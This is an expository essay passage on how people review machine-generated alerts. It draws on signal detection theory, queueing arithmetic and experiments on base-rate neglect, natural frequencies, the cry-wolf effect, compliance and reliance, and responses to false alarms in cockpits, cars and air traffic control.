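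According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses cost more than false alarms. The calculation supports low thresholds if the costs are right. But it assumes that every review costs $20, even the forty-thousandth of the day, that someone is available to do it, and that reviewers are as likely to recognise a real event as they would be with only a few alerts to check. If reviewers recognise only half the real events they see, the break-even probability doubles to 0.04%.

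### When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can clear them

The detector with a d′ of 4 and a hit rate of 90% raises about 3,370 alerts a day, enough to keep 35 reviewers busy. If the owner employs 30, they can clear 2,880 a day, so the backlog grows by 490 a day and reaches 14,700 after a month.

If the reviewers take the oldest alerts first, each new alert at that point waits about five days. That delay could be acceptable for an audit of old invoices, but a review that late would be useless against an intruder who needs only an afternoon. If they take the newest first, they review recent alerts promptly but never reach about 15% of all alerts, including 13 of the 90 real events flagged each day. They could also keep up by spending a little over four minutes on each alert instead of five. That may do no harm, but the same approach fails when the shortfall is larger. For example, the 35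 reviewers who can handle the detector with a d′ of 4 would have only 24 seconds per alert if its d′ were 3.

Delays appear even when there are enough reviewers on average, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Suppose one reviewer can clear 12 alerts an hour. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of five minutes, queueing theory gives an average time from alert to decision of 1 ÷ (12 − arrivals per hour) hours. This is 10 minutes with 6 alerts an hour, one hour with 11, and five hours with 11.8. Trying to keep every reviewer fully occupied therefore creates long waits.

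When capacity is fixed, reviewing the alerts with the highest scores usually makes more sense. Capacity then determines the threshold, and a weak detector leads to missed events instead of long hours. Two reviewers can check 192 alerts a day between them. If they checked those with the highest scores, they would see about 28 of the 100 real events if d′ were 3, about 63 if it were 4, and about 90 if it were 5.

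Under these conditions, an owner who judged the system by its PPV alone would see no reason to hire a third reviewer. With a d′ of 4, a third of the alerts that reach the two reviewers are real, which would please most security teams. But the detector also discards items with a 5% chance of being real, and reviewing one of those would cost $20 and prevent an average loss of $5,000.

### The reviewer as a second detector

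So far, the calculations have mostly assumed that every real event a person reviews is caught. In practice the reviewer is a second detector with error rates of their own. When the reviewer sees only what the machine flags, an event must pass both:

system hit rate = machine's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate on the real events it flags

If each is 90%, the system catches 81% of events, and even a perfect reviewer could only raise that to 90%.

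Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse this arrangement in settings like flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then examines the data and decides what to do. In their model, performance depended heavily on how the machine's threshold interacted with the person's monitoring strategy. Designers usually choose the threshold that works best for the machine alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this isn't the best setting for the machine and person together. They concluded that adjusting the machine to the operator's workload could greatly improve performance.

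For example, the detector with a d′ of 4 creates 281 hours of review a day at a hit rate of 90%. Raising the threshold until the hit rate falls to 80% cuts this to 73 hours, so the same staff could spend almost four times as long on each alert. The machine and reviewers together then catch more events if the reviewers' own hit rate rises by more than an eighth. If it rises from 75% to 90%, for instance, the system's hit rate goes from 67.5% to 72%, even though the machine catches fewer events. If the reviewers were already catching 95% at the lower threshold, the system would catch fewer events after the change. We can't tell from the arithmetic which situation is more common, though experiments have found that people respond more slowly when few alerts are real.

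Multiplying the hit rates also assumes that the person and the machine make errors independently. Sorkin and Woods treated the two as watching partly correlated channels, which means that they tend to make the same mistakes. A person looking at the same blurred X-ray image as the machine will often mistake the same harmless object for a threat. If the reviewer had only the machine's score, a review would amount to a second, stricter threshold on that score, and the owner could get the same result by changing the machine's setting. A reviewer adds more by gathering separate evidence, such as by opening the box or telephoning the account holder.

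Reviewers also have a threshold for calling an alert real. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, uses evidence independent of the machine's, and receives alerts with a PPV of 2.7%. To be right as often as possible, the reviewer should call an alert real only on very strong evidence. The reviewer would then confirm only 21% of the real events the machine flags, and the system as a whole would catch 19% of all real events. If missing a real event is 100 times as bad as escalating a harmless item, the best threshold is lower. The reviewer would then confirm 93% of the real events the machine flags, but would also escalate about 1,020 of the day's 3,280 false alerts. An employer who scores reviewers on the share of alerts they classify correctly rewards the stricter threshold.

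Some operators have no evidence beyond the alert itself. Manzey and colleagues give the example of a pilot who sees an in-flight icing alert and can't check it. Weighing the benefits and harms of acting leads such an operator to act on every alert if PPV is high enough and on none if it isn't.

People seem to adjust their thresholds less than is optimal in theory. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which operators became more willing to say "yes" when an automated aid's answer was "yes" and less willing when it wasn't, but the shifts were too small. An operator who adjusts too little in response to a good aid wastes some of the information it provides.

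A small experiment suggests that a person can even make a good detector worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of bags using a simulated aid. Unlike the reviewer in the cargo example, they saw the images the aid marked as safe as well as the ones it flagged. When the aid gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, the students' d′ was higher than the aid's own, by about 70% when the aid was right 70% of the time and by 11% when it was right 90% of the time. When the 90% aid used four levels of confidence instead, the students' average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by relying on the aid alone. There were only six students at each level of accuracy, and Zhou had excluded another participant for being less accurate than the aid, which if anything makes the students' results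 look better.

Wickens and Colcombe offer some evidence against raising the threshold. They tested student pilots who steered a simulated aircraft while an imperfect system alerted them to traffic conflicts. In a second experiment they lowered the alert threshold, which raised the hit rate from 78% to 91% and the false-positive rate from 29% to 47%. The pilots complied with alerts less readily but detected conflicts more accurately and flew better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, so even at the lower threshold 72% of the alerts were correct. That gave the pilots good reason to keep checking alerts, whereas a reviewer with a PPV of 2.7% would have to check an average of 37 alerts to find a real one.

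## Experiments on how people judge a single alert

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people estimate the probability that an alert is real, usually by giving them a short written problem and asking for a number. Many of the problems come from medicine, where the alert is a positive test result, but the calculation is the same as for a detector's PPV. Subjects typically never learn the outcome of the case they judge.

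### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky ran one of the best-known studies of base-rate neglect (*On the Psychology of Prediction*, 1973). They told 85 paid volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Each volunteer read five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer (or, on half the forms, a lawyer). Another 86 volunteers read the same five descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

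The odds of picking an engineer are 30 to 70 in one case and 70 to 30 in the other, a factor of 5.44 apart. A description multiplies both odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the odds implied by the two groups' answers should also differ by this factor. If the group given the lower odds rates a description at 50%, the other should rate it at about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

The volunteers did understand the base rates. When they knew nothing about a man, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But the median answer was 50% in both groups after they read a useless description of Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues.

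Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how closely a description resembles their picture of an engineer, then report the resemblance as a probability. People seem to do this even with evidence they distrust. In another of their studies, 114 graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a tidy, unsociable student called Tom W., supposedly based on personality tests he took at school. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the typical psychology student expected such tests to predict correctly only 23% of the time.

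These sketches differ from alerts in important ways. The volunteers had no hit rate or false-positive rate to work with, so nobody could calculate the right answer for a single sketch. Engineers were also common in both groups, whereas detectors often look for very rare events. Studies of how doctors interpret test results are more similar to alert review.

### Doctors and test results

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians, junior hospital doctors and medical students about a test with a 5% false-positive rate for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. They had to estimate how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. Most overestimated this PPV, according to *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014), which repeated the question with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. Only 14 gave the correct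 answer of 2%, Science News reported in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was 95%, which 27 people gave, according to a passage quoted in Greenspun's 2015 blog post, which has the same title as the study.

The question doesn't give the test's hit rate. The 2% answer assumes that the test catches every case, which gives one true positive and about 50 false positives per 1,000 people. A lower hit rate would lower the PPV further, so 95% is wrong at any hit rate.

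Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use mammograms when deciding whether to perform a biopsy. He gave them a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. According to the Association for Psychological Science, roughly 95 in 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%. The correct answer is just under 8%. The Association's figures are rounded, so the 2014 study, which gives exact counts, is firmer evidence that the error is common.

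Eddy's physicians seem to have given roughly the hit rate instead of the PPV. The two differ so much here because about ten times as many women have a positive mammogram as have cancer. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* calls this confusion frequent among clinicians, and *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation* reports it among medical students.

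The 1978 question gives no hit rate, so people could not have confused that with the PPV. The popular answer of 95% is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. But some of the 27 people who gave this answer may instead have taken the false-positive rate to mean the share of positive results that are false, as some authors in meteorology journals have. Under that definition, 95% would be correct. These people would have misunderstood a term and may not have neglected base rates at all, although they would still give a patient the wrong number.

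Some people who advise others about a single test result are even more certain. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes earlier research on AIDS counsellors and clients at low risk of infection. Most counsellors said false positives never occurred, and half said a low-risk person who tested positive was certain to have the virus.

A wrong probability doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 75% and one who puts it at 8% would probably both order another test, though they might disagree about starting treatment. Opening a flagged box makes sense at either probability, but evacuating the building might make sense only at 75%. These questions asked for a probability rather than an action, so their answers matter most for alerts where the right response differs between 8% and 75%.

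### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that percentages cause much of the difficulty. They rewrote such problems in natural frequencies, which are the counts a person would collect by observing cases one after another. The table shows Eddy's problem in both formats.

| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women who have breast cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 |
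| Women with cancer who test positive | 80% | 8 of these 10 |
| Women without cancer who test positive | 9.6% | 95 of the other 990 |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |
| Answer | 7.8% | 8 of 103 |

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's subjects solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if the subject's notes also showed sound reasoning. In a later study by the same two researchers, clinicians solved 10% with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

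Natural frequencies help because they already include the base rate. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, so the subject only has to add and divide. This works only if all the counts come from the same sample. Suppose a vendor says that a detector catches 99 of every 100 threats and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 harmless items. These counts come from separate groups, so the buyer still can't tell how rare threats are.

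McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile two decades of research on this effect. Their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, combined 35 papers with 9,611 participants. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) summarises the result: 4% of people solved the problems with percentages, and only 24% with natural frequencies. In individual experiments, the success rate with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%.

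Weber and colleagues found that many participants given natural frequencies converted the counts back into probabilities and then tried to do the harder calculation. Extra steps also lower the success rate. In one experiment, Girotto and Gonzalez gave people the number of correct rejections instead of the number of false alarms, which added a subtraction, and the success rate fell from 53% to 35%. Ayal and Beyth-Marom, in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that the rate fell from 55% with one step to 10% with four.

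The arithmetic is easy enough for children, but *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* suggests that some people are unwilling to make the effort. Chapman and Liu tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

The success rates may also make people look worse than they are, because the studies score each answer as right or wrong. An answer of 15% to Eddy's problem is marked wrong, just as 80% is, although an estimate of 15% would lead to sensible decisions in most cases.

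Training seems to help a lot. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer describes a study of 160 gynaecologists. Given percentages, 21% of them could work out the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram. After they learned to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could. The study compares the same doctors before and after a course, so we can't tell from it how much they would have gained from another kind of teaching.

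### How far people neglect base rates

In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Koehler argued that psychologists had overstated the problem. In his view, people almost always give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task. Even the study of engineers and lawyers gives this some support, since the five-point difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Kahneman and Tversky reported this in 1973, but a year later their *Judgment under Uncertainty* described the judgments of the two groups as "essentially the same".

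A five-point difference is still small when the correct difference for a typical description is more than 30 points. The study gives good evidence that people use base rates too little, but not that they ignore them. Kahneman and Tversky had expected people to give base rates more weight in some other situations, such as when people have no clear stereotype of each outcome.

Koehler also objected that the correct answer to these problems is often unclear. For example, Kahneman and Tversky told volunteers that the descriptions of engineers and lawyers were drawn at random from a set of 100, but had written Dick's description to be uninformative. A volunteer who suspected this had less reason to rely on the stated proportions.

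The same two psychologists devised another problem, about a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. The standard answer is a 41% probability that the cab was Green. This assumes that the share of Green cabs in the city is the right base rate for cabs that have accidents at night. If half of the cabs on the road at that hour were Green, the answer would be 80%. A commentary on Koehler's article suggested that some questions of this kind may have no single correct probability.

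This objection is much weaker for Casscells's question. Even if the test caught every case, an answer of 95% would be correct only if the base rate were almost 50%, rather than 0.1%. Someone judging a real alert may have good reason to doubt the quoted base rate, but when events are this rare, only an enormous error in that rate would justify near certainty.

Gigerenzer goes further than Koehler, concluding that the evidence as a whole doesn't show that people generally reason incorrectly about base rates, because they can reason correctly when the information is presented the right way. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that three quarters of people failed in the format he recommends, although the gynaecologists' results suggest that many of them could learn.

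Researchers also disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that the human mind evolved to handle counts, because people have always encountered events one at a time. Psychologists in the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky developed a rival explanation, the nested sets account, which holds that people do better whenever they can see which groups contain which. A good diagram can then have the same effect, without any special ability to process counts. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review both explanations and note how much they overlap. Either explanation would support showing a reviewer the real alerts as a part of all alerts.

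### Learning base rates from experience

Psychologists had a more favourable view of human judgment before the 1970s. As Fenwick and colleagues recount, Phillips and Edwards proposed that people are "intuitive statisticians" who revise their beliefs in roughly the right way, though often by too little. In later experiments where participants learn by seeing how often events occur together, children, adults in societies without written numbers and even some animals make judgments that match the frequencies around them. Armstrong and Spaniol (2017) and Schulze and Hertwig (2021) found that people who do this well may still struggle with written problems.

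The written experiments therefore apply best to people who rarely see alerts, such as a manager who hears that a fraud system has flagged an employee, a judge who learns of a DNA match, or a police officer who stops a car because a camera flagged its number plate. Like Eddy's physicians, they have to interpret one signal, perhaps with some published error rates, and have little experience of how such signals usually turn out. The experiments suggest that they will often overestimate the chance that the alert is real.

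A reviewer who handles hundreds of alerts and finds out which were real doesn't need to calculate the PPV, because the share of past alerts that were real is a good estimate of it. But experience can mislead when real alerts are very rare. If the PPV is 1%, someone who has checked 100 alerts has a 37% chance of having seen no real ones. A reviewer who has seen none could easily conclude that the detector is worthless, which is the opposite of the error that Eddy's physicians made. Reviewers who never learn the outcome, or who dismiss alerts without opening them, gain no reliable estimate.

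Professional training could also make a difference, even for people who see few alerts. Fenwick and colleagues cite studies in which people learned to solve these problems in either format and retained the skill. They also report that mathematically trained people can solve difficult versions with percentages, but the evidence they cite is their own manuscript, still in preparation.

For a manager or judge with a single alert, it may be better to supply the PPV than to explain how to calculate it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tried a shorter version of their problems, which gave only the total number of positive results and the number of those that were real. Subjects needed only to put one number over the other, but 50% of answers were correct, compared with 46% for the standard version. An organisation that keeps records could tell the manager that 12 of the last 400 alerts were real, or 3%,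 as long as the base rate and the threshold haven't changed since. The percentage is worth including with the count because Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that when a question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if it asked for a probability instead of a count.

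## Experiments on how people respond to a stream of unreliable alerts

Operators have to respond to a series of alerts, rather than judge a single one as people do in a written problem. They are usually doing something else at the same time, and they may learn from experience how often the machine is right. To study this, experimenters typically give people a main task, such as steering a cursor on a screen, and interrupt it with alerts that are sometimes false. They vary the reliability of the alerts and record how often and how quickly people respond.

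### Slow responses to alerts that are usually false

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) tested how the PPV of warnings affects how quickly people respond to them. Warnings interrupted participants as they performed a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses, so turning to a warning at once could reduce a participant's reward for tracking.

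People responded quickly when PPV was high, and most responses were slow when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so few would have been close to the average.

Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the payoffs in the experiment. An example with invented numbers shows how a slow response can be the right one. Suppose that a person loses 2 points by dropping the tracking task to answer a warning, and 10 points by answering a real warning late. Answering immediately is then worthwhile if PPV is above 20%. It gains an average of 6 points per warning at a PPV of 80%, and loses 1.5 at a PPV of 5%. Close to 20%, a person can mix fast and slow responses and lose almost nothing, which could explain the two clusters.

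The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that not every slow response is careless. Payoffs matter as much as the PPV. A security analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has a strong incentive to work quickly and may never hear about a missed intrusion. The analyst could respond optimally to those incentives and still leave the employer badly protected.

### Crying wolf and probability matching

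In the cry-wolf effect, people respond to alerts more slowly or less often because earlier ones were false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named it in his 1983 book on the psychology of false alarms, *Cry Wolf*. A slow response may be soon enough for a faulty pump but too late to prevent a collision, while someone who rarely responds misses most of the real events.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of subjects answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. A subject who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, for example, would answer about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so of subjects used an all-or-none strategy.

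Matching is a poor policy if the operator cannot tell one alert from another. Suppose 100 identical-looking alerts include 10 real ones, and answering any alert costs $20. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Alerts answered | Real events missed | Total cost if each miss costs $1,000 | Total cost if each miss costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Match | 10 | 9 | $9,200 | $1,100 |
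| Answer none | 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Each answer has the same expected value, so the best policy is to answer either every alert or none, as with the pilot's icing alert. Matching is never the best policy, and it does the most damage when alerts are usually false but well worth checking. The detector with a d′ of 4 from the workload example flags 90 real events a day with a PPV of 2.7%. A person who matches would answer about 91 of its 3,370 daily alerts and find two or three of the real events.

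Real alerts seldom look identical, though. An operator who answers only the 10 most suspicious-looking alerts in 100 has the same response rate as a matcher but may find most of the real events. An occasional check can also reveal that PPV has changed, which someone who never answers can't discover. An experiment has to rule out both of these reasons for answering some alerts before it can identify matching as a mistake.

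*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* examined matching in choices with money at stake. People kept matching even when they had no way to identify or exploit a pattern in the outcomes. When the experimenters described the alternative of choosing the likelier outcome every time, many matchers rated it as better. Matchers also scored lower than others on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The results suggest that many people match because the better policy doesn't occur to them. If so, an employer could improve reviewers' choices just by stating the policy, such as "open every alert from this detector", provided they have enough time to follow it.

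People can also respond too much. In a laboratory study by Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, some warnings were not valid, so the best response was to ignore them. Participants adjusted only partly and kept responding to the invalid warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were built into the display that participants were judging.

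### Compliance and reliance

Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. For example, a driver who brakes at every collision warning is complying, while one who reads a text message because no warning has sounded is relying on the system.

In theory, compliance should depend on PPV, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then make people answer alerts less readily, while misses would make them watch more closely for events the machine overlooks. Watching takes attention away from other work, so misses can harm a pilot's flying even when the pilot catches the missed event. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes research in which people who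 had come to rely on an aid were worst at detecting an event the first time the aid missed one.

Several experiments tested this division in simulated drone flights. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had people navigate a drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems with an imperfect aid. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where participants looked. One group had an aid that was always right. Two others had an aid that was right 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other. The results broadly fitted the theory.

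Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Wiczorek and Meyer report in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that the version published in 2007 found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. They cite two other experiments with the same result. False alarms therefore seem able to reduce people's trust in a machine when it is silent, even though a machine that alerts too readily is less likely to miss an event.

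There are at least two explanations. False alarms may be more noticeable than misses and so damage overall trust more. Alternatively, reliance may be more fragile than compliance, because people with any doubts about a machine are reluctant to risk overlooking something dangerous.

Outside the laboratory, the distinction between reliance and compliance applies to some jobs more than others. A pilot or driver can look for hazards that the machine hasn't flagged, but the staff in the cargo example never see an unflagged box. They have to rely on the scanner whether they trust it or not, so only their compliance can vary. Misses are also much harder to notice when events are rare. In an experiment, a detector may be wrong two times in five when it gives no alert, but at work even a poor detector is nearly always right when it gives none, so few operators would learn from experience that it was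 poor.

### When an aid does more harm than good

Below some level of reliability, people would do better without an aid. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 results from 20 experimental studies of machines that tell people whether something is wrong, and put this level at about 70% correct. Wickens and Colcombe, who cite that paper, put it at around 75%, or a d′ of 1.35.

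Neither number is a sharp boundary. The experiments differed in how difficult the task was without help, and an aid that is right 75% of the time is more useful to someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time than to someone who would be right 90% of the time. People can also limit the damage by ignoring a bad aid, but Wickens and Colcombe report that they often keep relying on one even when they would do better without it.

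Like other accuracy figures, the percentage is a poor guide when events are rare. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 only if half the items are real events and the aid produces misses and false alarms equally often. In the workload example, the detector with a d′ of 3 is right about 96% of the time, far above the break-even point, although nearly all its alerts are false. The synthesis supports using an aid with that much discriminability, but an employer can't use it to predict whether reviewers will keep opening the alerts.

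People who choose a warning system may also misjudge how much false alarms matter. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked laboratory subjects how much they would pay for signals with different error rates. When the event was unlikely, subjects didn't lower their offers enough to account for the cost of extra false positives. When it was likely, they didn't lower them enough for extra missed events. Neither attitudes to risk nor skill at updating probabilities fully explained this. The best explanation was that subjects treated the two kinds of error alike, which is a costly mistake for someone buying a detector when nearly every item is harmless.

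### Traffic alerts in a simulated cockpit

The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, in which student pilots performed better with a lower alert threshold, showed little sign of a cry-wolf effect. The average response times in the two experiments, 9.49 and 8.86 seconds, did not differ reliably. Pilots were about a second slower with the lower threshold when steering was easy or when the system used graded alerts, but not across all conditions.

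With the simple on-off alert, lowering the threshold reduced PPV only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. The system missed far fewer conflicts and its alerts were only slightly less trustworthy, which may explain why the pilots could spend more attention on flying.

Wickens and Colcombe also measured compliance and reliance more directly. They took a fast response to a correct alert as a sign of compliance, and a slow response to a conflict the machine had missed as a sign of reliance. With the simple alert, both were higher at the lower threshold. This doesn't fit their general conclusion that compliance fell as false alarms increased, and it further weakens the study's evidence for a cry-wolf effect. They couldn't fully explain why the pilots became so much more accurate, but a delayed response may have given conflicts time to become obvious.

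The benefit to flying is also uncertain. Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments with the same kind of cockpit display and reaches the opposite conclusion about the pilots' other work. Aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. A lower threshold gives the pilot less need to watch for missed conflicts but causes more interruptions, and which effect is larger probably varies with the task. Interruptions should matter more when PPV is very low, and Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems with a PPV well below 50%.

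### False alarms that make sense to the driver

People may respond differently to different kinds of false alert, although PPV counts them all the same. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared two kinds. An unnecessary alarm has a visible cause that the driver judges harmless, such as a parked car that straightens its position. A false alarm, in the paper's narrower sense, has no apparent cause and seems random.

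Sixty-four drivers spent about 27 minutes in a simulator and met 17 traffic events, of which 12 were harmless and 5 required action to avoid a crash. One group had no warning system. A second had a perfect one, which sounded only for the 5 dangerous events. The other two groups received those 5 alarms and 12 more, which came at the harmless events for one group and 100 metres before or after them for the other. Both of these systems therefore sounded 17 times and had a PPV of 29%.

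Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms but 35% of the random ones, and slowed by an average of 3.35 metres per second compared with 0.23. The traffic explains part of this gap, since drivers sometimes braked at the harmless events without an alarm. But those who heard an alarm there braked more often than those who didn't.

Drivers' reactions to danger are the more telling comparison. Four of the five dangerous events unfolded slowly enough for drivers to watch, and every warning system sounded for those four.

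| Extra alarms | Response to the four slower dangerous events | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect system) | Slowed more than drivers with no warning system | 3.3 |
| 12 unnecessary | Braked more often than any other group | 3.8 |
| 12 random | Slowed less than drivers with the other two systems and swerved more often | 2.5 |

After random alarms, drivers slowed no more than people who had no warning system, so they seem to have lost most of the benefit. But the half of each group who were distracted by having to search for phrases on a touch-screen still benefited, lifting off the accelerator sooner with any of the three systems than without one. None of the systems made a clear difference in the last dangerous event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, and collisions were too rare to compare.

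A simple rule that a lower PPV leads to less compliance can't explain these results, because two systems with the same PPV had opposite effects. Unnecessary alarms, unlike random ones, at least give the driver evidence that the system can recognise situations that might become dangerous. It may therefore matter to people who build detectors whether false alerts come from harmless items that resemble the event or from faults that look like noise. Alerts caused by harmless items may be harder to remove but easier for people to tolerate. Even so, the unnecessary alarms led drivers to brake more at harmless events, and drivers might become less patient after months of them. At the speed they were driving, the alarms came about once a mile, compared with about once per 100 miles in a road test that Lees and Lee cite.

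### When people can check

Some operators can check an alert instead of just obeying or ignoring it. Wiczorek and Meyer note that participants in earlier experiments, including the one by Manzey and colleagues, checked most alarms from low-PPV systems when the experiment allowed it. This is encouraging for alert review, where the reviewer's job is to check alerts.

Their own experiment examined what makes people check. Seventy-two students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3. A machine also gave an answer, "target" or "no target". Students could decide immediately or look at the picture for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a correct decision, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for taking a second look. The second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage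 points.

One machine had a PPV of 60% and was right 80% of the time when it reported no target. A second had a PPV of 80% and was right 60% of the time when it reported no target. A third was right 80% of the time whether or not it reported a target. The experimenters also told half the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for both groups.

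Students checked the machine's answers more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. The difference came mainly from students' use of the machine with the low PPV, which they checked the most under the cancer description and the least under the tissue description. Students also checked "no target" answers more than "target" answers, even when the two were equally trustworthy. This supports the idea that people are especially reluctant to miss a target, although Wiczorek and Meyer don't regard it as settled.

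The effect of PPV itself was less clear. On average, students who thought they were screening for cancer checked both kinds of answer often when the machine was prone to false alarms. But the interaction between type of machine and type of answer was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a low PPV changes which answers people check. Its firmest result is that changing the description of a task can change how much people check, even with the same error rates and payoffs. A reviewer who thinks of the job as clearing a queue may therefore check less than one who thinks of it as looking for bombs.

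### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect among professional controllers at American control centres. They studied records of 495 alerts that warned of two aircraft coming too close, along with the aircraft's tracks and what the controllers did. About 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across centres.

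Air traffic controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones. The researchers found no evidence that controllers left real alerts unanswered or responded to them late, as would be expected if they had stopped paying attention. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which suggests that they had already seen the problem on their own displays.

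The experiments gave reason to expect slower responses, but they conflict with this study less than they first appear to. The controllers could check each alert against independent information, as the students in the digit experiment could. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also real, a much higher proportion than for most detectors of rare events. The study was observational, and centres may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. It is good evidence that a false alert rate of about half doesn't inevitably make skilled people unresponsive, but it provides little evidence about reviewers whose alerts are 99% false and who have no other warning of a real event.

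### Fatigue or sound inference

As with hospital overrides, people may ignore an alert because they are tired or because they have correctly concluded that it isn't worth answering. Rest or shorter shifts might help a tired reviewer, but would not help one who has worked out that the alerts are nearly always false.

An experiment could separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of their PPV by varying the two independently and telling people the PPV at the start. If they weren't told, a decline in responses during the session might only mean that they were learning how unreliable the alerts were.

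| Change | If people are making a sound inference | If people are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts with the same known PPV | Responses stay the same | Responses become slower or rarer |
| A rest with no change in PPV | Responses stay the same | Responses recover |
| A new detector with a higher stated PPV, but no rest | Responses improve at once | Responses improve little |

Review accuracy would provide another clue. Suppose a fresh reviewer confirms 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. Later in the day, the reviewer confirms only 70% of the real ones. If the share of false alerts confirmed has also fallen, to 5%, d′ is about 2.2 and the reviewer has become stricter. If that share is still 20%, d′ has dropped to about 1.4 and the reviewer has become worse at telling real alerts from false ones. An employer who saw only the missed events couldn't distinguish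 these cases.

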